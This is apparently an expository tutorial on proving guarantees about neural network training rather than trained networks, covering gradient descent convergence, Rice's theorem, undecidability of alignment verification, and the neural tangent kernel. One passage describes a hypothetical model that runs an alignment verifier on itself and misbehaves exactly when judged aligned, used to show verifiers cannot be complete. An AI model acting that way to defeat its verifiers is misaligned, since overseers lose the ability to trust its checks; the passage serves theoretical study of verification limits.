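# Proving properties of the training procedure rather than of the trained network

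## What it means to prove something about training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose the general form of the function, collect examples of the behaviour they want, and run a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the function fits the examples. Someone who wants a mathematical guarantee about such a system can try to prove something about the finished function or about the procedure that produced it. Proving something about the procedure is appealing partly because a single theorem might cover networks of many different forms. How much such a theorem guarantees depends on its exact conditions, which are easiest to see in a case small enough to work by hand.

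### The parts of a training run

The standard example of a network is the feed-forward network, which Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, define as an alternation of matrix multiplications and fixed nonlinear functions. With three layers it looks like this:

f(x; θ) = σ₃(W₃ σ₂(W₂ σ₁(W₁x)))

The formula is read from the inside out. The input x is a list of numbers, for instance the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The network multiplies x by the matrix W₁, applies the nonlinear function σ₁, and does the same in each later layer. A popular choice of nonlinear function is the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The weights, θ, are the entries of all the matrices. The architecture consists of the number of layers, the width of each one, and the choice of nonlinear functions.

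Training scores the network with a loss L(θ). Each training example incurs a penalty for the gap between the network's output and the right answer, and L(θ) is the average of these penalties. If the penalty is squared error, the loss is zero exactly when the network reproduces every training answer.

Gradient descent (GD) lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each weight. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so the update moves the other way:

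θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The number η is the step size, or learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same update but estimates the gradient from one example or a small batch, because using all the data at every step would take too much computation. The weights before the first step are the initialisation, usually drawn at random. Hyperparameters are settings that someone chooses before training begins, such as step size, batch size and layer width.

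Theorists often replace the steps of gradient descent with gradient flow, the smooth motion that the steps approach as their size shrinks to zero. Gradient flow is often easier to analyse, as *Compressive Sensing* (2026) notes, but a computer can only run the stepwise version. A proof about the flow still has to be extended to gradient descent.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break a deep learning system into an architecture, a dataset, a task (the loss) and a learning rule, which includes the initialisation and the hyperparameters. With the loss counted among the settings, training is a map:

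(architecture, data, initialisation, settings) → weights

For SGD, the inputs to training also include the random order of the examples. Fixing all the inputs determines the trained weights.

The claim "this network has property P" is about one trained network, and proving it means dealing with that network's particular weights. The claim "every network that this procedure produces, under conditions C, has property P" is about the training procedure, and it covers networks that nobody has trained yet. P therefore has to be something that all those networks share. Fitting every training example is a plausible candidate, but knowing the capital of Peru is not, unless C includes a good deal about the data.

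### One data point, worked through

A linear model with two weights, w = (w₁, w₂), outputs w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ on an input x. It is trained on one example, the input x = (3, 4) with the target 25, and the loss is ½(w·x − 25)².

The loss is zero everywhere on the line 3w₁ + 4w₂ = 25. Such a continuum of solutions is typical of models with more weights than examples. Bartlett and colleagues point out that for linear models with d weights and n examples, the solutions form a flat set of dimension at least d − n, which here is 2 − 1 = 1.

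Write e for the error, w·x − 25. The gradient of the loss is e times x, so one step of gradient descent is

w ← w − ηe·(3, 4)

To see what the step does to the error, take the product of both sides with x and subtract 25. Since x·x = 9 + 16 = 25, the new error is e − 25ηe, or (1 − 25η)e. Each step multiplies the error by the same factor, 1 − 25η, and everything about convergence follows from the size of that factor. Starting from w = (0, 0), where the error is −25:

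| Step size η | Factor 1 − 25η | First three errors | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.5 | −25, −12.5, −6.25 | The error halves at every step |
| 0.04 | 0 | −25, 0, 0 | One step lands on a solution |
| 0.06 | −0.5 | −25, 12.5, −6.25 | Each step overshoots, but by less and less |
| 0.08 | −1 | −25, 25, −25 | The weights jump between (0, 0) and (6, 8) for ever |
| 0.10 | −1.5 | −25, 37.5, −56.25 | The error grows without limit |

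Training converges if the factor lies strictly between −1 and 1, which means η must be positive and below 2/25 = 0.08. Gradient flow has no such limit. Its error at time t is −25e^(−25t), where e here is the base of natural logarithms, and this always decays to zero. A theorem about the flow alone therefore can't show that training diverges at a step size of 0.1.

Every update is a multiple of (3, 4), so weights that start at (0, 0) stay on the line through the origin and (3, 4). They end up at (3, 4), the only point on that line with zero loss, which is also the zero-loss solution with the smallest norm. If the weights start at (4, −3) instead, the output is 12 − 12 = 0, so the error is again −25, and the run goes through the same errors at the same speed. But the weights end up at (4, −3) + (3, 4) = (7, 1), where the loss is also zero because 21 + 4 = 25.

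Both models fit the training data perfectly, but they can give different outputs on a new input. On (4, −3), the model with weights (3, 4) outputs 12 − 12 = 0, while the model with weights (7, 1) outputs 28 − 3 = 25. If training starts from weights c times (4, −3), the trained model outputs 25c on that input, so one can get any output there by choosing the starting weights, and the model will still fit the data perfectly.

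Bartlett and colleagues set out the general theorem. If the step size lets gradient descent on squared error with a linear model converge, it converges to the solution closest to its starting point, which is the solution of smallest norm when it starts from zero. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) proves this with the argument just given, in more dimensions. One lemma shows that gradient descent stays in the span of the training inputs if it starts there, and another shows that the span contains only one solution, the one with the smallest norm.

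Three separate questions have come up, and the example gives each its own answer.

- *Does training converge?* That depends on the step size, with the limit at 2/25.
- *How fast?* The error shrinks by the factor 1 − 25η per step. (Optimisation theorists call this a linear rate, though the decay is exponential.)
- *To which solution?* That depends on the start, and the step size has no influence on it.

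A theorem can settle one of these without settling the others. For example, a proof that training reaches zero loss, however quickly, does not help predict the output on (4, −3). A procedure's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well is called its implicit bias. In classifiers and deep networks, this bias takes more complicated forms than a tendency to reach the solution nearest the starting point.

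It also depends on the procedure. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) observes that coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time, might reach a different solution of the same least-squares problem. In the example, coordinate descent that starts from zero and solves for w₁ first stops after one step at a different solution, (25/3, 0), where the loss is zero and the output on (4, −3) is about 33.

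In a linear model, the step size does not affect which solution gradient descent reaches, but it can when weights are multiplied together. Every solution on the line 3w₁ + 4w₂ = 25 has the same curvature, 25 in the steepest direction, so the same limit on the step size, 2/25, applies to all of them. By contrast, the loss (ab − 1)² is zero wherever ab = 1, but its curvature varies among those solutions. The largest curvature at such a point is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and 8.5 at (2, ½). The limit of 2/25 is an instance of a general rule, and *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent* (2026) gives a version for a broad class of loss functions. For almost every step size and starting point, if gradient descent converges, the largest curvature at the point it reaches is at most 2 divided by the step size. With a step size of 0.4, that maximum is 5, so outside the exceptional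 cases gradient descent cannot converge to (2, ½), while the rule still allows it to converge to (1, 1).

"Almost every" excludes exceptional starting points. In the one-point example, a run with a step size of 0.1 that starts exactly on the line of solutions has zero gradient and stays there, so it converges despite violating the limit. A random start has probability zero of landing on that line.

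### How to read a training theorem

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a book-length survey of deep learning theory, identifies the mathematical object each theory controls, the assumptions that make the control valid, and the phenomena that fall outside the theory. For theorems about training, it also helps to identify what the theorem quantifies over (all datasets or only some, all starting points or only most) and, if it is probabilistic, what is random.

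*Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) contains a good theorem to practise on. The theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units, trained with squared error on n examples. Gradient descent adjusts the first layer and leaves the second at its initial values.

- *Quantifiers.* The theorem covers every dataset whose inputs have length 1, whose answers stay within a fixed bound, and in which no two inputs are parallel. It holds at every step k of the run.
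- *Assumptions.* The first-layer weights start as independent Gaussian draws and the second-layer weights as random signs. The width m is at least of the order of n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³), and the step size is at most of the order of λ₀/n².
- *Conclusion.* If u(k) is the list of the network's outputs on the training inputs after k steps, and y the list of right answers, then ‖u(k) − y‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ₀/2)ᵏ ‖u(0) − y‖².
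- *Probability.* All this holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random initialisation.

In the one-point linear example, the squared error shrank at each step by a fixed factor that depended on η and on the number 25. Here λ₀ replaces the 25. It is the smallest eigenvalue of an n-by-n matrix that records how strongly a gradient step on one training example changes the output on another, averaged over random weights. In the one-point example, that matrix has a single entry, x·x = 25. The error decays exponentially as long as λ₀ is positive, and Du and colleagues prove that it is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel.

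So the theorem proves that training converges and bounds how fast, but it does not identify which solution training reaches. Its conclusion covers only the outputs on the training inputs, so two networks could both satisfy it and still disagree about a new input as sharply as (3, 4) and (7, 1) do.

The width the proof requires depends on λ₀, and hence on the data, so no single width works for all datasets. As two inputs become nearly parallel, λ₀ approaches zero and the required width approaches infinity. Halving the failure probability δ requires eight times the width. With a thousand training examples, the factor n⁶ is already 10¹⁸, which makes the required width impractical. These conditions are sufficient, though, and training may well succeed without them. *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) also gives a sufficient condition that is stricter than it needs to be in some cases.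 It proves that SGD on a linear model converges to the solution nearest its start if the step size is at most 1/‖x‖² for every training input x. With one data point, SGD and gradient descent are the same algorithm, so the bound for the example is 1/25, half the true limit.

The probability in the theorem of Du and colleagues refers to the draw of the initial weights. A value of 99% means that 99 out of 100 initialisations lead to a run that behaves as promised. It doesn't measure how often the trained network is right. The probability also comes from the initial weights in the one-point example, if both are drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s. Training never changes the component of w along (4, −3), so the final output on (4, −3) has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 5s, and with a probability of about 95% it lies within 10s of zero. This is a theorem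 about the training procedure, and it even covers an input outside the training data, but it gives only odds for any one finished run. To find out what a particular trained network outputs for (7, 1), one has to run it on that input.

Some theorems about training involve no probability. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) studies linear classifiers, which sort inputs into two classes by the sign of w·x. Its main result holds for any dataset that some linear classifier can sort without error, any starting point, and any step size below a stated limit, which again has the form of 2 divided by a bound on the curvature. Under these conditions, the direction of w converges to one particular direction determined by the data alone. The starting point therefore has no effect on the final direction, whereas in the least-squares example it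 had a permanent effect on the result. The theorem covers a wide range of datasets, starting points and step sizes, but it applies only to linear models.

Theorems about training also differ in when their conditions can be checked. Width, step size and the angles between inputs are all known before training starts, so the theorem of Du and colleagues could in principle support a guarantee in advance. The rule about curvature applies only "if gradient descent converges", and in general one has to run gradient descent to find out whether it does.

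### Why the procedure might be the easier target

The hope is that training code is easier to reason about than a trained network because it is shorter and easier to understand. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, whereas the trained network consists of millions of weights. People understand the code well enough to teach it to students, but Lillicrap and Kording argue that even with a complete record of the weights, nobody can say how the network tells a cat from a dog beyond pointing at the arithmetic. The code also exists before training starts, so one can reason about it without waiting for the result. Simon and colleagues make a similar case. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden", they write, and researchers can record every weight, gradient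 and loss value during training.

That argument works for the training procedure, which is short, but the map's input also includes the data, which are far longer. Lillicrap and Kording themselves argue that most of the information in a working network comes from the world, which is complicated and probably does not compress, and large current models learn from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). A theorem about training must either assume something about those data or hold for every dataset, in which case it can establish only what is true of every dataset. Simon and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, which they attribute to complexity rather than opacity: simple ingredients interact in high dimensions, and nobody has yet found a simple description of natural data.

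Proving properties of the finished network is also hard. If an architecture can run arbitrary programs, Rice's theorem from computability theory applies to its trained networks, so no algorithm can decide, for every such network, any non-trivial question about what the network computes.

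## Impossibility results: what universal computation rules out

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, underlies many arguments that nobody can prove what an AI system will do. By the theorem, every non-trivial property of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written, is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it, as with "the output is always a prime number". Moving from the trained network to the training procedure does not by itself avoid the problem, because a training procedure can also run arbitrary programs if someone chooses the network and its starting weights for that purpose.

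### Rice's theorem and the safety of AI systems

The theorem follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, explains how this becomes a result about safety. Given any program p that does nothing unsafe itself, one can write a new program that first runs p and then performs an unsafe action. The new program acts unsafely exactly when p stops. An algorithm that could tell, for every program, whether it acts unsafely would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

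In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the theorem to alignment, the question of whether a system does what its designers intend. They assume a judge is given, a computable function that takes an input and the model's output and returns true or false. A model counts as aligned if the judge returns true on every input. They argue informally by supposing that there is a verifier that can correctly decide whether any model is aligned, and then building a model that contains a copy of it. The model runs the verifier on its own code, then produces an output the judge rejects if the verdict is "aligned", or only outputs the judge accepts if the verdict is "misaligned". The verifier is therefore wrong about this model.

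Alfonseca and colleagues concluded from Rice's theorem that it is impossible to ensure that a superintelligent system is safe. CSER replied that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers care about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict, and researchers have proved an operating system correct. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this objection, and assumed that a superintelligent machine might run arbitrary programs as subroutines. CSER answers that engineers could in principle build the machine so that it doesn't run them.

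The reply is logically correct, but its examples are all programs that people wrote, and in the case of the operating system, people also proved it correct. Nobody writes the program that a trained network carries out, so the reply doesn't settle whether training produces networks that anyone can verify.

Melo and colleagues propose avoiding the general question by restricting how models are built. They start from a finite set of components and operations that provably have the desired property, and they admit only models that combine those components by those operations. For example, a classifier's output may need to be a probability. If its last operation is a sigmoid, whose values always lie between 0 and 1, the output stays in that range whatever the weights are, so no training procedure can move it outside. They also describe a filter for any model that always halts. The filter runs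 the judge on each output and replaces any rejected output with a default that the judge accepts. The filtered system is aligned by construction, but only relative to the judge, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

### Finite networks are decidable but hard to verify

Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory and running time, which no actual network has. A feedforward network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops. As Melo and colleagues point out, if its input has L bits, we can run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and check every output, so its alignment is decidable. But the number of inputs makes this impractical. A 28-by-28 greyscale image with one byte per pixel has 6,272 bits, which allows about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ different images.

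Verification tools can do better than trying every input, because a ReLU network is a linear function once we fix which units output zero, and a computer can check a linear function quickly. But 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, patterns of zero and non-zero units. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying even linear specifications of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves every instance of such a problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size.

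NP-hardness is a much weaker obstacle than undecidability because it concerns the worst case. A particular network may still be easy to verify, and Agarwal notes that exact solvers are practical for components of moderate size, such as embedded controllers. Faster methods can fail to verify properties that are true. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lay between 0.5 and 1, then applied interval bound propagation, which passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer to compute a guaranteed range for the output. It certified boxes covering up to 49% of the region, but for the whole region the guaranteed minimum was only 0.0002. Agarwal takes this as an example of a sound method failing to certify a safe system. However, the network was right on only 95% of a grid of test points, so the property may be false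 somewhere in the region.

Agarwal also argues that any fast verifier will certify some misaligned system or reject some aligned one. A fast verifier can query only finitely many inputs, and a misaligned system could agree with an aligned one on all of them. This argument works for a verifier that sees only outputs, but a verifier that reads the weights has more information. In Agarwal's own example, a classifier outputs 1 when x exceeds a threshold θ and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A verifier that can read θ can check this without any queries.

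Large language models fall on the finite side of this divide. Agarwal observes that a deployed model with a fixed context window and finite numerical precision is not Turing-complete, so it cannot simulate every Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory). *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no fixed transformer (the architecture behind these models) with finite precision can evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even if it writes out intermediate steps. Rounding makes the signals that encode a word's position repeat, and it can reduce the influence of distant words to exactly zero.

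Qiao and colleagues also prove that the limit disappears when a program calls the transformer in a loop and stores the results in an external memory. Such an agent can simulate any Turing machine, carrying out one of the machine's steps in each cycle of the loop. Rice's theorem therefore applies to agents in the idealised case of unlimited memory. Melo and colleagues suggest forcing the loop to stop after a set number of steps, which makes questions about the agent decidable again, though not necessarily easy to answer.

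### Gradient descent can run programs

A training run is also a program. If the data, random seed and number of steps are fixed, the run eventually stops, and anyone can find out what it produces by running it. But a theorem about training has to cover many runs at once, and gradient descent can carry out essentially any computation with a suitable choice of network and starting weights.

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, ask whether SGD can learn everything that any efficient algorithm can learn. In their setting, a function F labels each string of n bits with +1 or −1. The learner knows the family that F comes from but not F itself, and has to predict F on new strings after seeing labelled examples. Abbe and Sandon require that the starting weights not depend on F, because anyone who knew F could write it directly into them.

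They prove that SGD with one example per step is universal in this sense. Suppose that some algorithm learns the family with accuracy α from a number of examples polynomial in n and in time polynomial in n. Then there is a polynomial-size network, with starting weights that a computer can construct in polynomial time, on which SGD reaches nearly the same accuracy in polynomially many steps.

The proof builds a computer inside the network. Abbe and Sandon design some parts of the network to perform fixed calculations, with weights that SGD leaves unchanged. Other parts serve as memory, with weights that SGD changes in a way the designer controls. When an example arrives, the fixed parts compute the emulated algorithm's next step and cause the gradient step to write the result into memory. SGD makes no update on an example that the network already labels correctly, so the emulated algorithm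 would otherwise receive a biased selection of the data. Abbe and Sandon avoid this by attaching random bits to each example. The construction still works with a small amount of noise in the weights.

SGD can emulate any efficient learning algorithm. If one such algorithm produces classifiers with a hidden flaw, then no theorem about SGD can rule out that flaw for all networks and all starting weights. Abbe and Sandon similarly conclude that a proof that deep learning fails at a task needs further constraints.

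Welper (2020), in *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training*, gives a more literal construction. It starts with an ordinary network and any Turing machine that reads the training data, always halts, and outputs weights for that network. Welper adds fewer than 12 layers and proves that gradient descent on the extended network ends up computing exactly what the original network computes with the machine's weights. It works as follows:

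1. The first gradient step copies the training labels into some of the weights and flips a switch, so that later gradients flow only through the added layers.
2. Each further step carries out one step of the Turing machine. The machine's states correspond to the corners of a simplex (a triangle, generalised to more dimensions), and Welper shapes the loss so that a gradient step from one corner lands exactly on the corner for the next state.
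3. When the machine halts, a final step flips the switch back, and the original network runs with the weights that the machine has computed.

The construction is deliberately artificial. It uses operations that block gradients in chosen places, and a version of gradient descent that keeps some of the weights inside the simplex. In one version the loss never rises, but the added layers are wide enough to encode every possible state of the machine, and Welper calls the value of that result questionable. In a second version the width grows only linearly with the machine's memory, but the loss sometimes rises.

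Welper's theorem uses machines that always halt, so an undecidability result requires one more step. Given any program p, we can build a Turing machine that receives n training examples, runs p for n steps, and outputs good weights if p is still running and bad weights if p has stopped. This machine always halts, so for each n there is an extended network on which gradient descent produces the corresponding result. Gradient descent produces bad weights for some n exactly when p eventually stops. So no algorithm can decide, for every such family of networks, whether gradient descent ever produces bad weights.

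Rice's problem therefore applies to training too. CSER's reply also applies, because the result is about arbitrary networks and starting weights, while practitioners use particular ones.

### Learning in games, and why a single loss is different

When several learners train against each other, undecidability appears in a much simpler setting. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, study matrix games, in which a table of numbers A fixes the payoff for each pair of actions. A player keeps a probability xᵢ for each action i, and the replicator dynamics, a standard model of learning and of evolution, changes it at the rate

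dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ((Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx)

The bracketed term is the payoff of action i minus the current average payoff, so actions that do better than average become more common. Andrade and colleagues prove that for some choice of A these dynamics can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. They take a known system of polynomial equations that simulates such a machine and embed it exactly in a game. Their upper bound on the number of actions in the game is about 10¹⁷.

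Whether the dynamics ever enter a given region is therefore undecidable for some games. Convergence to an equilibrium is a question of that kind, so no method can settle it for all games. The proof relies on continuous time. For multiplicative weights, the stepwise algorithm that approximates the replicator dynamics, Andrade and colleagues can simulate only machines whose running time has a known limit, because the approximation error grows with every step.

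Ordinary training has a single loss L. Under gradient flow, L changes at the rate dL/dt = −‖∇L‖², so it falls whenever the weights are moving, and the weights can never return to a position they have left. In a game, no single quantity has to decrease. For example, if one player adjusts x to lower xy while the other adjusts y to raise it, then dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x, and the point (x, y) moves in a circle forever. Andrade and colleagues mention potential games, in which one shared function tracks every player's incentives, as a special case that theorists understand better.

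A falling loss rules out cycles but not computation. In Welper's first version, the loss never rises and gradient descent still runs the program. Gradient descent with finite steps can also cycle, as the one-point example did at a step size of 0.08. So the theorem about games does not carry over to training on a single loss, but the difference between the two settings does not prove that convergence on a single loss is always decidable.

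### A limit on noisy gradient descent with large batches

Abbe and Sandon also prove a negative theorem, and it holds for every architecture and every initialisation. It concerns gradient descent that averages the gradient over m fresh examples at each step and adds a little random noise to every weight. If F is a random member of the family, the probability of mislabelling a new input satisfies

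error ≥ 1/2 − (JF/σ)(1/m + CP)^(1/4)

Since random guessing has an error of 1/2, the theorem is informative when the subtracted term is small. Its symbols have the following meanings.

- *σ* is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise added to each weight at each step.
- *m* is the batch size.
- *JF*, the junk flow, measures how far gradients would push the weights if the labels were random. One trains the network on random labels, multiplies the length of the average gradient at each step by the step size, and adds up the results over the whole run. JF depends on the network and its starting weights, but not on F.
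- *CP*, the cross-predictability, measures how much two random members of the family have in common. One draws two functions F and F′ independently, averages the product F(x)F′(x) over all inputs, squares that average, and then averages the square over the draws of F and F′.

For example, let the inputs be 100 bits, each +1 or −1, and let F be a monomial of degree 10, meaning the product of ten of those bits, chosen at random. Two different monomials agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their product averages 0, while the product of two identical ones is always 1. CP is therefore the probability that two random draws pick the same ten bits. There are about 1.73 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten bits out of 100, so CP is about 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁴.

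Suppose that JF/σ is 100. A run of 10,000 steps would give this value if the step size were 0.01, the average junk gradient had length 0.01, and σ were 0.01. The bound then depends on the batch size:

| Examples per step, m | (1/m + CP)^(1/4) | Lower bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Full batch (no limit on m) | 0.00049 | 0.45 |
| 10¹² | 0.0010 | 0.40 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.0032 | 0.18 |
| 1.6 × 10⁹ | 0.0050 | 0 |
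| 1 | 1 | −99.5, so no information |

With a full batch, the network is right at most 55% of the time, whatever its architecture. The theorem puts no limit on the error when each step uses between one and 1.6 billion examples. It also puts no limit on the error for simple families such as monomials of degree 1, where CP is 1/100 and the subtracted term is above 30 even with a full batch.

Other methods can learn these monomials easily. Each labelled example gives one linear equation modulo 2 about which bits belong to the product. Slightly more than 100 random examples almost certainly determine the answer, and Gaussian elimination finds it quickly. By the universality theorem, SGD can do the same from specially built starting weights.

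Full-batch gradient descent fails because it averages the gradient over all inputs. The gradient measures how small changes to the weights would alter the network's correlation with F, and hardly any function correlates with a randomly chosen monomial like F. The contributions of different examples therefore nearly cancel, and a tiny amount of noise hides what is left. This cancellation doesn't occur when the gradient is computed from a single example.

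What SGD can learn depends as much on the precision of its gradients as on batch size. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) studies gradients with rounding error ρ and batches of size b. SGD can simulate any algorithm that learns from samples if bρ is small enough, but if bρ² is large enough, it can do no more than an algorithm that sees only approximate averages over the data. When the number of bits of precision grows polynomially with the size of the problem, even full-batch gradient descent can simulate any algorithm that learns from samples.

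The negative theorem also applies to ordinary random starting weights, and Abbe and Sandon can strengthen it in that case. If the starting weights are drawn independently from one distribution, all 100 input bits are statistically interchangeable, so training is equally likely to succeed on every set of ten bits. Failure on a randomly chosen monomial then implies failure on each particular one. The universality theorem has no such version for random starting weights.

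### Limits on learning in general

The monomials are hard for one kind of gradient descent but easy for Gaussian elimination, whereas the no-free-lunch theorem covers a case where every learning algorithm does equally badly. Suppose F's label for each input is set by a separate fair coin toss. The training labels then carry no information about the label of any other input, so every algorithm, including gradient descent on any network, has an expected error of exactly 1/2 on inputs it has not seen. A theorem that guarantees good predictions on new inputs must therefore assume something about the data.

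The no-free-lunch theorem does not restrict claims about the training examples themselves, such as the convergence theorem of Du and colleagues, which holds even for random labels.

Whether a set of assumptions makes learning possible can be undecidable. Caro (2021), in *Undecidability of Learnability*, studies this question for probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A class of functions is PAC learnable if some learner, given enough examples, will with high probability do nearly as well as the best function in the class. A class of two-valued functions is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

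Caro turns any Turing machine M into a class of functions on the natural numbers. If M is still running after n steps, functions in the class may give n any label. Otherwise, they must all give n the label 0. If M stops after K steps, the class can label K inputs freely, so its VC dimension is K and it is learnable. If M never stops, the VC dimension is infinite and the class is not learnable. An algorithm that decided learnability for every class would therefore solve the halting problem. Caro also shows that for any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic and can express the relevant statements, there is a learnable class that the system cannot prove learnable.

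This undecidability cannot arise for a single network of fixed size and finite precision, because its weights have only finitely many settings. The network can therefore represent only finitely many functions, so its VC dimension is finite. Caro's theorem rules out a general test for all classes of functions, but analysing a given architecture does not require one.

### What a theorem about ordinary training has to assume

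A theorem about training can avoid these obstacles if its conditions exclude them. A guarantee about new inputs needs a condition on the data, and natural images or text must satisfy that condition for the guarantee to apply to them. Claims about what gradient descent can or cannot learn need to state both the batch size and the noise or numerical precision, and to limit the size of the network, the step size and the length of the run. Abbe and Sandon explain why their own theorem needs such limits. Without a limit on size, for instance, one could build a network with a separate section for every possible F.

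The condition on the starting weights matters most for judging whether the universality constructions apply to ordinary training, because a random draw is extremely unlikely to satisfy it. Suppose a design has 1,000 weights, each of which must start within 10⁻⁶ of its intended value. A standard Gaussian draw falls in such an interval with a probability below 8 × 10⁻⁷, so all 1,000 do so with a probability below 10⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰. Hidden units are interchangeable, so the same design can appear in many arrangements, but there are fewer than 10²⁵⁷⁰ of them, which keeps the total probability below 10⁻³⁴³⁰.

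This shows only that random weights will not match a given design. It does not prove that training from random weights never amounts to running a complicated program, since other starting points might have the same effect. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that gradient descent and SGD fail from random starting weights, even without added noise, if the typical correlation between F and the output of a random network shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial in n.

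Qiao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training has zero probability of producing a transformer that reproduces a machine such as the arithmetic evaluator on inputs of every length, even with infinite precision. One condition is that the trained weights have an absolutely continuous distribution, which means they have zero probability of landing in any given set of zero volume. Training can easily violate this condition, though Qiao and colleagues call it clearly reasonable. In the one-point example with a step size of 0.04, a single step puts the weights exactly on the line of solutions, which has zero area. Weights stored with finite precision also violate the condition, because they can take only finitely many values.

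Training also doesn't always start from random weights. Welper compares the extended network to the products of transfer learning and meta-learning. Transfer learning starts with weights from earlier training on a related problem, while meta-learning chooses starting weights that a few gradient steps can adapt to a new task. These starting weights aren't independent random draws, although they aren't hand-built computers either. A theorem that assumes random starting weights therefore covers the first stage of training, but any later stage needs a theorem that assumes different starting weights.

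## Exact results in the infinite-width limit: the neural tangent kernel

Theorists can solve training exactly for randomly initialized networks in the limit of infinitely wide layers. In this limit, training follows a linear equation whose solution gives the network's output on any input at any point in the run. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) derived the equation for feed-forward networks in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, and later papers extended it to nearly every architecture in common use. Critics object that a network in this limit cannot learn its own features, and feature learning may be much of what makes real networks work.

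### How outputs change during training

Suppose that a network with weights θ outputs a single number f(x), and that training minimises half the sum of the squared errors, ½Σⱼ(f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)². Gradient flow then moves the weights at the rate

dθ/dt = −Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ) ∇f(xⱼ)

where ∇f(xⱼ) lists the slopes of the output on xⱼ, one for each weight. By the chain rule, the output on any input x changes at the rate ∇f(x)·dθ/dt. Substituting the first expression into the second gives

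df(x)/dt = −Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ)(f(xⱼ) − yⱼ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

The function K, called the neural tangent kernel (NTK), measures how much a gradient step on x′ changes the output on x. K is large when the gradients for the two inputs point in similar directions, and a step that lowers the output on one input then also lowers it on the other. If the gradients are perpendicular, K is zero and training on one input has no immediate effect on the other.

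The equation is exact for a network of any width. For the linear model w·x, the gradient with respect to w is x, so K(x, x′) = x·x′. In the one-point example, K(x, x′) is 25 for (3, 4) with itself and 0 for (3, 4) with (4, −3), so training never changed the output on (4, −3). The matrix in the convergence theorem of Du and colleagues is also an NTK, but it uses gradients with respect to the first layer's weights only and is averaged over random draws of those weights.

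In a nonlinear network, the gradients depend on the weights, so K changes during training and the equation is usually too hard to solve. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, replace the network with its linearisation around the starting weights θ₀:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

This model is linear in the weights, although it can be as nonlinear in x as the original network. Its gradient with respect to the weights is always ∇f(x; θ₀), so its kernel never changes. If a network stays close to its linearisation throughout training, a solution for the linearisation is approximately a solution for the network.

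### Why the kernel stays fixed in a wide network

Yang and Littwin (2021), in *Tensor Programs IIb*, show the mechanism in a network with one hidden layer of n units and a single number x as its input:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ vᵢ φ(uᵢx)

All the weights start as independent draws from a standard Gaussian, φ is a smooth nonlinear function, and training adjusts only the uᵢ. The slope of the output with respect to uᵢ is vᵢφ′(uᵢx)x/√n, so the kernel is

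K(x, x′) = xx′ · (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ² φ′(uᵢx) φ′(uᵢx′)

Apart from the factor xx′, this is an average over n independent units. By the law of large numbers, it approaches a fixed value as n grows, so two very wide networks with different random weights start with almost the same kernel.

The kernel also barely changes during training. Every slope contains the factor 1/√n, so over a fixed training time each uᵢ moves by an amount of order 1/√n. Each term in the average, and therefore K itself, changes by about the same amount.

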